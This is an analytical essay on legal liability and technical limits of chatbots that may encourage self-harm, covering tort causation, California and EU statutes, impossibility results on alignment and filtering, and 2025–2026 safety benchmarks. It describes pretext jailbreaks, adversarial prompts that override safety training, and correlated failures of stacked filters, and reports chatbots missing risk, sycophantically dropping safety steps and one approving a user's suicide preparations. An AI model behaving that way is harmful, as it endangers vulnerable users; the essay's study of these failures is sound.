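One objection to leaving this to tort law is that jurors decide after a child has died, and psychologists have shown that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave participants the same facts about the risk of a flood and asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against it. Most of those who judged the question in advance thought the flood too unlikely to justify the expense, while most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city negligent for not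 paying.

Jurors who have just read a teenager's last messages will find it difficult to care about the 999,999 conversations that went well. Judges can tell them to consider only what the operator knew at the time, but these instructions don't work very well. Records from before the death probably help more. If an operator tested a safeguard, found that it prevented few failures and produced many false alarms, and wrote down its reasons for rejecting the safeguard, jurors can at least see how the decision looked then. The risk assessments that SB 1119 requires will create some of those records.

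Juries may also reach opposite results about the same chatbot. One might accept a failure rate that another finds outrageous, and an operator couldn't learn from either verdict what rate is safe. One judge in San Francisco makes the pretrial rulings in the coordinated cases, but that coordination doesn't bind juries elsewhere, and the state attorneys general have brought overlapping claims in nine state courts. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) adds that courts provide remedies only after harm has occurred, and calls for Congress to require reasonable precautions in advance, as it did for cars and toys.

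An absolute rule would be more consistent in one respect, since every chatbot with any foreseeable failure would break it. Juries or judges would still disagree, as clinicians do, about whether a particular reply encouraged self-harm. Treating the best and worst chatbots alike would also do little for safety.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide

Causation is the more serious problem because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They have made exceptions for defendants, such as jails and hospitals, that had charge of the person. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. Operators can cite that case when their chatbot missed a warning sign, but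 it helps them less when the chatbot encouraged the death, which the pastors had not done.

In California a cause has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it needn't be the only one. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine had been having suicidal thoughts for years. A defendant can't escape liability merely because its victim was fragile, and a company that knows a user is fragile has more reason to be careful. But if Raine would have died anyway, the chatbot's replies, however awful, were not a legal cause of his death.

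Even where a chatbot's failures cause deaths, statistics alone may not prove that a failure caused a particular death. Suppose that, among comparable at-risk users, 10 in 100,000 die within a month if the chatbot never encourages self-harm, and 15 in 100,000 die if it does. The failures cause five extra deaths per 100,000 users, but the chance that a failure caused any one of the 15 deaths is only 5/15, or one third. Civil plaintiffs must prove causation on a balance of probabilities, so all 15 families would lose on this evidence alone. In general, if a failure multiplies the risk by R, the share of deaths attributable to it is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2.

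Chat logs can improve on the statistics as evidence of causation. They may show that a user was hesitating, that the chatbot argued against telling a parent, and that the user then dropped the idea. Few suicide cases have had such a detailed record of the person's thoughts. Where the logs are ambiguous, tort law could leave operators paying for fewer deaths than their products cause, and they would then have too little incentive to take the precautions the Hand formula requires. A statute that penalizes inadequate precautions without requiring proof of injury, as SB 1119 does in part, can restore some of that incentive.

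### New statutes on AI liability

California's AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI, for example, can't avoid liability by arguing that ChatGPT chose its own words, but it can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The law may have little practical effect, since judges would probably have been skeptical of the autonomy defense anyway.

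Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the federal AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle the dispute over whether AI systems are products or services by classifying them as products. It would also let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue the systems' developers. Its design-defect provision, like section 2(b), centers on a reasonable alternative design, so it would not require a chatbot to be incapable of harm. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

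The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm without proving that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, which is closer to California's consumer expectations test than to the Restatement. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the directive's preamble mentions the foreseeable behavior of children. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so a European plaintiff will need more evidence than a rival chatbot's better scores.

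The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can rely on a presumption that it exists, which the company may rebut. A company can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was insufficient to discover the defect, although member states may remove that defense. The defense will be hard to use for chatbots that encourage self-harm, because operators have known about the problem for years.

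## Whether the probability of failure can be zero

Turner Loesel's objection to AB 1064, that it demanded certainty from a probabilistic technology, sounds like a mathematical claim. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A language model gives every possible reply, including every harmful one, some probability.
2. Safety training makes harmful replies rarer, but some input can always bring them back.
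3. No filter can block every harmful reply without also blocking harmless ones.

If all three are true, an open-ended chatbot can't have a failure probability of zero. There are proofs for versions of all three, but only under conditions that a real product may not meet.

### The probability of a single reply

The first premise is that no token gets a probability of exactly zero. This follows from softmax, the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, and *e* raised to any power is greater than zero.

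Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, which begin a supportive reply, a neutral reply and a harmful one, and the model scores them 5, 3 and −4. Then *e*⁵ is 148.4, *e*³ is 20.1 and *e*⁻⁴ is 0.018, which add up to 168.5. The probability of the harmful token is 0.018/168.5, or about one in 9,200.

| Opening token | Score | Full sampling | Temperature halved | Top two tokens only | Top token only |
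|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 5 | 88.07% | 98.20% | 88.08% | 100% |
| Neutral | 3 | 11.92% | 1.80% | 11.92% | 0 |
| Harmful | −4 | 0.011% | 0.0000015% | 0 | 0 |

Halving the temperature reduces the probability of the harmful opening to one in 67 million, but no temperature above zero eliminates it. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are all positive under full sampling, so any reply can follow any input. On the strictest reading of AB 1064, no possible input may lead a chatbot to encourage self-harm, so a chatbot that samples this way is unlawful regardless of its test results.

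Even if the probability of failure is always positive, it can be too small to matter. A billion conversations a day since the Big Bang would total about 5 × 10²¹. If the probability of failure were 10⁻³⁰ per conversation, nobody would expect to see even one failure in that many, and it would be strange to call one foreseeable.

Many products also don't use full sampling. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives every other token a probability of exactly zero. Sampling from only the few most likely tokens does the same to the rest. Either method violates the premise, as the last two columns show.

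Neither greedy decoding nor truncation makes the chatbot safe. Under greedy decoding, each input leads to one reply, so the probability of failure for a given input is either zero or one, and the operator has to know which inputs lead to failure. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, which is too many to test. Truncation removes a harmful token only where the model gives it a low probability, and the same token may be among the most likely elsewhere in the conversation.

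In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) showed that models can still produce harmful replies when sampling is truncated to the ten or twenty most likely tokens at each step. Their program searches the possible replies to one fixed request and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. It never finds them all, so the true probability is at least this total. They tested small open models from Microsoft and Meta on requests for dangerous or criminal information.

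Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful replies. The search usually found some, and it established lower bounds on the probability of a harmful reply that ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to just over one in a million, depending on the model, the request and the temperature. If 900 million people each sent the request with the highest lower bound once a week, the model would produce at least 1,200 harmful replies a week. In one experiment, the text became harmful whenever the software drew a particular token, which was improbable but still among the ten most likely. None of the requests concerned self-harm, and several experiments counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three listed words, which is a much cruder test than checking whether a reply encourages self-harm.

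### Whether some prompt always defeats training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the best-known argument that safety training can't be complete. They score every sentence from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good, and describe the model's probabilities, P, as a mixture of two text generators:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

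Here P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad generator before anyone has typed anything. The theorem requires that:

- α is greater than zero;
- the bad generator's average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt;
- the two generators stay distinguishable, so that each new sentence from the bad one carries, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, about which of them wrote it.

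Under those conditions, for any small number ε, there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score for its next sentence below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than about this many sentences:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof is essentially Bayes' rule. Each sentence typical of the bad generator multiplies that generator's odds by about *e*^β, so even a tiny starting weight soon grows large. If α is one in a million, β is 2 and ε is 0.1, nine sentences are enough. Better training that cut α to one in a trillion would raise the number only to sixteen.

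Several common precautions make the required prompt longer but don't rule it out. A system prompt increases the required length in proportion to its own length. Generating *n* replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds only ln *n* to the sum in brackets. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good generator, so the user has to supply more text. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because the prompt shifts the whole model toward bad behavior, including its top token.

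The theorem's weak point is what it assumes about the model. Anyone can split a probability distribution into a better part and a worse part, but the theorem needs a worse part that behaves badly after every possible prompt and always remains distinguishable from the better part. Giving every token a positive probability doesn't guarantee that such a part exists. Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2, and a few sentences shifted its behavior roughly as they had predicted. But they tested agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, not self-harm, and used a separately trained model in place of the worse part because nobody can extract the real one.

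Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem applies only to a model, not to a finished product with an output filter, an age check or a rule that ends the session. If the operator limits conversations to fewer sentences than the prompt needs, failure is no longer guaranteed, although a shorter prompt might still cause it. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that alter the model's internal calculations while it is running, but those methods don't guarantee that the model won't fail. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents one such method, acknowledges that a worst-case guarantee would need a perfect classifier for all possible prompts and replies, and that a classifier trained on finite data can't be perfect.

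Most importantly for a law about children, a child might never write the kind of prompt that the theorem shows to exist. The theorem gives no failure rate for ordinary conversations. It does suggest why long conversations might go wrong without any attack. If a good reply counts as evidence for the good generator, a bad reply should count as evidence for the bad one and make the next bad reply more likely. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards weaken over long exchanges, which fits this explanation, but the theorem doesn't prove that this is the cause.

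### Banning words and banning meanings

A filter could make up for a model's failures if it caught all of them. This is easy for a list of banned phrases. A program can read the reply once from start to finish, detect without error whether it contains a banned phrase, and block it if it does.

A model can encourage self-harm without using any particular phrase. A filter that blocked "come home", the words in Sewell Setzer's alleged last exchange, would block thousands of innocent messages and miss the same invitation in other words. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls a ban on particular strings syntactic censorship and a ban on meanings semantic censorship, and argues that semantic censorship can't work perfectly.

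The first argument by Glukhov and colleagues uses Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. It holds that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible computer program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and only some programs have it. A filter that had to block every harmful program a model might write would need such an algorithm. But the theorem assumes unlimited memory, as they acknowledge, and a message that encourages self-harm isn't usually a program.

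The second argument covers replies of limited length. If a filter allows some replies and forbids others, one can always pair forbidden replies with allowed ones and treat each allowed reply as a code for its forbidden partner. If the model can apply any such code and the reader might know how to reverse it, a filter that checks only the text can't rule out a hidden meaning, so it must forbid everything or allow everything. This is a serious problem for a company trying to keep secrets from a determined adversary, but it matters much less when the reader is a 14-year-old reading plain English, with no code to reverse.

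*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states that if a model can produce every possible string, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a string violates it. If no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks every forbidden string must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

According to the paper, a perfect filter exists in principle for a real chatbot, because a maximum reply length makes the number of possible replies finite. That filter might be only an impossibly long list of correct answers. The proof also sets no minimum error rate, so an imperfect filter might still be wrong extremely rarely. The paper extends the result to messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but only for an idealized recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, and it states that this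 "is not a theorem about persuasion". So nobody has proved that encouragement of self-harm is undecidable.

"Encouragement" may not refer to a definite set of replies. The theorems assume a policy that already classifies every string as forbidden or permitted, but clinicians who graded chatbot replies often disagreed about which ones were harmful. A filter can't perfectly match the correct answer where people haven't agreed on one. Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use, instead of requiring that a system never produce a type of output defined by its meaning or effect.

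A perfect filter could also exist but take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove two results about this, both of which rely on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography:

- For filters on users' prompts, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Roughly, the model has time to work out a message that the filter doesn't.
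- For filters on replies, any model has a counterpart whose replies are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's replies.

Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their main proof are contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real attacks. They also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Harm is easy to recognize in a reply that bluntly urges suicide, but not in a gentle "come home" whose meaning depends on a conversation from last week. A filter small enough to run on every message may not take that conversation into account.

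### When safeguards fail together

Operators usually stack several imperfect safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them miss is the product of their separate miss rates. Three filters that each miss 1% of harmful drafts would then together miss one in a million (0.01³).

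Filters are unlikely to be independent, because some replies are hard for all of them. Suppose 2% of the harmful drafts are subtle and each filter misses 40% of those, but only 0.2% of the blatant ones. Each filter still misses about 1% overall:

0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 0.01

But the chance that all three miss is now

0.02 × 0.4³ + 0.98 × 0.002³ ≈ 0.0013

Three filters that share this weakness would all miss about one case in 780, nearly 1,300 times the rate for independent filters. A fourth filter with the same weakness would reduce the misses by a factor of only 2.5, while an independent one would reduce them by a factor of 100.

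The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities. The first filter misses 1% of harmful drafts, the second misses 32% of the drafts that got past the first, and the third misses 40% of those that got past both. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to calculate the safety of AI agents without assuming independence. An operator that knows only the three separate miss rates can safely conclude only that the stack misses no more than its best filter does, which here is 1%.

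Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a task.

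*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors overlap, especially among the more accurate models and those from the same developer. Buying a filter from another company might therefore help, though *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models used as judges were about as correlated across providers as within them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven stacked jailbreak defenses in which every pair that the testers could measure tended to fail together.

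*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a test can't show whether two safeguards fail together if one of them hardly ever fails during the test. An operator with excellent filters may therefore have no evidence that the filters fail independently, which its one-in-a-million figure depends on.

Layers still help. In the example, they cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.13%. But they can't cut it to zero unless one layer never misses or no draft gets past all of them. Even if the layers miss independently, the combined miss rate is a product of positive numbers, so it is still above zero.

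### Designs that could meet the standard

AB 1064's wording allowed operators to restrict what a model could write and who could use it. Some restricted designs can come close to the absolute standard or meet it.

#### Vetted replies

In this design, people write and approve a fixed set of replies, and the language model only chooses among them. Glukhov and colleagues describe a version with templates, which are approved sentences with blanks for details such as a name or date. The list is short enough for people to check all of it. If users must also choose their messages from a list, the operator can replace the model with a table that gives one approved reply for each message.

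The software can only print sentences from the approved list, so the probability of any other reply is zero, whatever the user types. But an approved sentence can still be harmful in context. "That sounds like a good plan" is a harmless reply to a child who describes a revision timetable, but it would encourage suicide if the child had described a suicide plan. The reviewers therefore have to either approve every pairing of message and reply, which is impossible if children can type freely, or keep only replies that are safe after any message. "Yes" fails that test, though "Would you like to talk to someone about this?" probably passes.

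A chatbot that only chooses from a list of prewritten replies could meet even the strictest reading of AB 1064. It would also be dull, and might strike a distressed teenager as cold, which clinicians say can drive people away. Woebot, a mental health app that closed in 2025, relied on replies its staff had written in advance, so the approach is workable for guided exercises. But such a chatbot can't explain an unfamiliar poem or follow a story about a friend. Its language model only selects replies, whereas people who ask whether a language model can be incapable of encouraging self-harm generally mean one that writes its own.

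#### A narrow subject

A less drastic option keeps the model writing but confines it to one subject. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a capable model with a small "guide" model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The system discards a draft if the capable model finds it far more probable than the guide does. This puts a ceiling on the probability of any given off-topic reply:

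P(reply | any prompt) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(reply)

G(reply) is the probability the guide assigns to the reply, N is the reply's length in tokens, T is the maximum number of drafts, and k sets how strict the test is. G(reply) doesn't depend on the prompt, so no prompt can raise the ceiling.

The guarantee makes the system less useful. In a test on medical questions, limiting the probability of each reply in a set of off-topic examples to one in 100,000 meant rejecting 15% of legitimate answers. The system's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7% under that limit, and to 47.7% under a limit of one in ten billion.

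The ceiling also applies to each reply separately. There are so many possible harmful replies that even tiny ceilings could add up to a substantial total, which Emde and colleagues say is impractical to calculate. They also say that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The method might keep a language model that tutors algebra from discussing suicide at all, but it wouldn't help a companion chatbot, the kind of product that prompted AB 1064, discuss it safely.

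#### Handing at-risk conversations to a person

An operator could also let the model respond freely until a conversation shows signs of suicide risk, then have a trained person take over. The model writes nothing after that, so it can't encourage self-harm.

Handing over at-risk conversations meets the standard only if the system recognizes every one before the model says something harmful. Recognizing risk requires judging what a child's message means, so classifying the input has the same problem as filtering the output. A classifier that catches 90% of at-risk conversations leaves one in ten with the model. To be certain of catching them all, an operator must hand over every conversation.

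Long before that point, staffing becomes a problem. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and flags 1% of them for staff to take over. If each takes half an hour, the service needs 5,000 hours of staff time a day, or more than 800 people working six hours each. Children would also lose some privacy, and some might stop confiding. Until it hands a conversation to a person, though, the system is still an ordinary language model, and good detection could make failures very rare.

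#### Closing the product to minors

The simplest way to comply with AB 1064 would have been to exclude children, since the bill prohibited offering certain chatbots to children, not the chatbots themselves. The requirement for checking age was less strict than the bill's main standard. Even from 2027, the check would have had to be only reasonable, not perfect.

Minors would have lost tutoring and translation as well as companionship, unless the operator offered them a separate product. Adults, and any teenager who got past the age check, would have kept an unrestricted language model that was just as capable of encouraging self-harm as before.

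## What tests of current chatbots have found

Nobody has shown that an open-ended chatbot can have a failure probability of zero, so the size of that probability matters. In 2026 several research teams published large tests of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Some tests simulate the ordinary behavior of a troubled user, while in others the tester deliberately pressures the chatbot by offering a pretext or asking repeatedly until it complies.

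Current chatbots often miss warning signs or fail to steer someone toward help. They seem to encourage self-harm outright much less often, but tests measure such encouragement less well than they measure omissions, and the headline figures seldom separate the two.

### Simulated teenagers

SAFE-Teen, published by Mock and colleagues in November 2026, covers 18 chatbots, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, adapting its messages to what the chatbot wrote. At certain points, such as when the chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers' software copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. For example, the teenager might accept the help in one copy and turn it down in another. This produced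 983 versions of the 106 scenarios.

Mock and colleagues ran the conversations with no system prompt and again with a "teen-aware" one, which included the user's age range and instructions to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and refuse harmful requests. This produced 32,555 conversations. A judge model, a language model that grades another model's replies, then marked each conversation against whichever of the test's 22 criteria applied.

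The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without the prompt and 24.9% with it. The prompt lowered every chatbot's failure rate. With it, the rates ranged from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at its highest reasoning setting to 43.6% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

These percentages are shares of scenarios, not conversations. Mock and colleagues counted a scenario as a failure on a criterion if the chatbot failed that criterion in any version of the scenario. Each scenario had about nine versions. If each version had an independent 6% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.94⁹, or about 43%. The versions aren't independent, but the method clearly raises the totals. In one comparison that counted versions separately, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

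Three of the 22 criteria come close to a ban on encouragement. A chatbot must not present suicide as a solution. It must not help anyone plan, prepare or hide an attempt, or judge how deadly a method is. It must not encourage self-harm or help someone do it or hide it. All three are among the 14 criteria in an area called acute harm and safeguarding. Nine of the 14 are duties to act, such as checking whether a user is in immediate danger. The table gives the failure rates in that area for seven of the chatbots.

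| Chatbot | Failures on acute harm, no added prompt | Failures on acute harm, teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.5% | 10.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (highest reasoning) | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6% | 30.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 51.8% | 48.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5's 10.5% is 28 failures in 266 ratings. Any number of those failures could be missed warning signs, so these percentages are not rates of encouragement.

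The omissions are common. When a teenager showed indirect signs of suicide risk, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time, with or without the prompt. When self-harm came up, they failed about 75% of the time. The prompt worked much better on things a chatbot should refrain from doing. It cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%, and on helping with substance misuse from 56% to 22%, though many of the improved replies on emotional dependence earned only a partial mark. Encouraging self-harm is also something to refrain from, so a good system prompt may well reduce it, but it won't help much when the chatbot doesn't recognize the danger.

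Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they write before replying, which gives some idea of why their replies fail. When the reasoning didn't mention the risk, 66% of the replies failed. The failure rate was 58% when the reasoning mentioned the risk but didn't plan every required step, and 14% when it mentioned the risk and planned every step. In 6% of cases, the chatbot identified the risk in its reasoning and then put off or dropped a required step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. In one such case, Grok 4.7 noted in its reasoning that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm, but decided not to ask about it. This deference to the user's wishes looks a lot like sycophancy, and it can leave a child in danger even when the chatbot says nothing to encourage self-harm.

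### Harmful suggestions and missing help

DistressBench, an October 2026 test of 25 models by Rein and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, comes closer to measuring harmful replies alone. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages in advance for its 718 conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of these and three in nearly all the rest. Three judge models voted on whether each reply met the criteria that clinicians had set for that conversation.

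One group of criteria required the reply to contain no dangerous, illegal or harmful suggestions. The median model met 94.5% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the best model met 97.0%.

These rates are also an imperfect measure of encouragement. A harmful suggestion can be bad advice that has nothing to do with approving of suicide, and counting it inflates the rate. The scoring also gave a blank reply zero on everything, so a filter that silenced a chatbot could lower its harmlessness score. But the judges graded only the last reply in each conversation, which lowers the rate, because a model that wrote something terrible in its second reply and recovered in its third could still pass.

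Clinicians often disagreed about which replies broke these criteria, so some of the last 3% may be disputed cases. The reference replies, which clinicians wrote or edited with the criteria in front of them, met only 98.7% of all criteria when scored by the same judges. Since even these replies didn't get a perfect score, the test can't establish that a chatbot never fails.

Omissions were again far more frequent. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognized the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted it to take to connect the user with help. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. Rein and colleagues read 200 of the conversations with omissions and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though often a generic one. Replies did not improve as the danger became more urgent.

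In a further experiment, Rein and colleagues showed each model a reply of its own that had failed a criterion, beside one that met it. In 85% of the failures, weighted by importance, the model could apply the criterion correctly when told about it but didn't prefer the better reply when not told. When the failed reply had left out a route to help, 39% of the models' written explanations defended the omission. Many omissions therefore don't come from an inability to understand what clinicians want. Developers may be able to train models to a different standard if clinicians can agree on one.

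### Longer conversations and higher scores

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) reported much more favorable results. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each a combination of a model, a system prompt and a reasoning setting. Some simulated users were at risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, or several of these at once, and others were at no risk. Conversations lasted up to 20 turns. On clinical judgment, which covers recognizing and interpreting risk, the average score was 99.8 out of 100 and the highest was 100.

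Scores for exploring a risk, for example by asking how immediate it was and what might protect the person, averaged only 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. For suicide as a whole, the average score was 89.3 and the highest was 96.4. For self-harm, the average was 92.3 and the highest was 98.8.

K-Bench gives no separate rate for encouragement of self-harm. One configuration had a perfect score for clinical judgment over 200 cases, but this does not show that its failure rate is zero.

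Vowels and colleagues also tried a therapeutic system prompt that asked for warmth, reflective listening and brief questions. It improved the score on risk in 24 of 61 matched comparisons and lowered it in 37. The teen-aware prompt in SAFE-Teen helped all 18 chatbots, perhaps because it named the behaviors to avoid, while the therapeutic prompt mostly described how to speak. More computation before each reply raised the score in nine of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 21. An operator therefore has to test the exact combination of model, prompt and computation it plans to release.

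### Companion apps and real conversations

These three tests sent text directly to the models through an API, an interface for outside software, but children use finished products. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes tests of companion chatbots through the interfaces that customers see, again with a language model playing the user.

In one conversation, a simulated user, an elderly widow, told a chatbot playing her friend that she had made preparations to die, in case she ever needed them. The chatbot described the preparations as a way to honor her late husband and spare her daughter. A reasonable reader would take that as approval, so it counts as encouragement even under the narrow definition. One conversation can't establish a rate, and the simulated user was an adult. But it is direct evidence that a companion chatbot on the market in 2026 was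 capable of encouraging self-harm, and the strictest reading of AB 1064 would require nothing more.

Companion chatbots may also be worse than general assistants. According to Scimex's *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis*, researchers who posed as teenagers in crisis, using cases from medical education, found that chatbots performed poorly overall and companions performed worst. This would be unsurprising, since a chatbot that stays in character and agrees with its user can fail in more ways than a general assistant.

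Common Sense Media (2025) worked with a Stanford laboratory to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently missed other mental health conditions. It also found that "performance degraded dramatically" in long conversations, as quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. OpenAI had acknowledged the same weakness three months earlier.

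Hardly anyone outside the companies can study real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Ash has a separate classifier that shows crisis resources when it detects risk. A judge model looked for conversations in which the classifier might have missed risk, and clinicians confirmed 80 of them. In 77 of the 80, Ash's own replies had given the user crisis resources. The user received none in the other three, which were all about self-harm without suicidal intent.

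Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with the chatbot Ash and found six with signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Ash had provided crisis resources in all six, but six cases are too few to estimate reliably how often it would miss one. All the users had agreed to share their data, and they may differ from users who didn't.

The audit by Stamatis and colleagues is good evidence about whether chatbots omit crisis resources, but the clinicians did not also look for encouragement of self-harm. A chatbot can provide a hotline number and agree that life is hopeless in the same conversation, so recording whether users received crisis resources does not measure encouragement.

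### The companies' own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic both test how their models handle self-harm over several turns of conversation, according to Vals AI, the company behind SAFE-Teen. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

Two months later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. A harder test measured whether the model could recover from a bad start. It had to take over real conversations partway through, after older Claude models had written the earlier replies, and it responded appropriately 70% of the time.

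Both companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are mainly useful as history. The figures also combine different kinds of failure. The 9% of conversations that OpenAI's model handled badly could include approval of suicide, a missing hotline number or a merely clumsy reply.

A failure rate applies only to its test distribution, the population of conversations that the test cases came from, so these rates cannot be converted into a count of real failures. OpenAI has estimated that about a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as reported in Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. Multiplying a million by the 9% failure rate in OpenAI's test gives 90,000 bad conversations a week, but the company picked hard cases for that test, and most real conversations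 are probably easier.

### Pretexts in 2025

Two studies from 2025 made it hard for companies to claim that they couldn't foresee deliberate pressure from users. For the report *Fake Friend*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. The group judged 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT replies harmful. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the harmful replies included detailed instructions on drug use and eating disorders.

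Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested six chatbots with two scripted conversations, one about self-harm and one about suicide. In each, the user first stated an intention to hurt themselves and then introduced a pretext. Four chatbots gave harmful information about self-harm, and two did so about suicide. Because the user had stated the intention a few messages earlier, these replies would count as encouragement under the broad definition, though not under the narrow one.

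Schoene and Canca showed that these chatbots could fail, but not how often. In their tests, the paid version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o failed on both topics, while the free version, which also ran GPT-4o until it reached its usage limit, failed on neither. The two versions may have had different safeguards, or the difference may have come from chance variation in the responses.

### The same tests on newer models

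In January 2026 Stamatis and colleagues repeated the jailbreak scripts on newer models, running each one 100 times. Ash, three GPT-5 models, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 all responded safely in nearly every run. Companies have evidently made substantial improvements since 2025. However, Schoene and Canca had sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity before publishing, so those companies already knew about the scripts. A model trained to resist a known pretext can still respond unsafely to a new one.

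The same study also tested the models on prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and they did much worse. Ten of these prompts asked about suicide and self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues sent each one 100 times, then did the same with a simple pretext added. The table shows how often a judge model classified the reply as potentially harmful.

| Model | Direct request | With a pretext |
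|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% |

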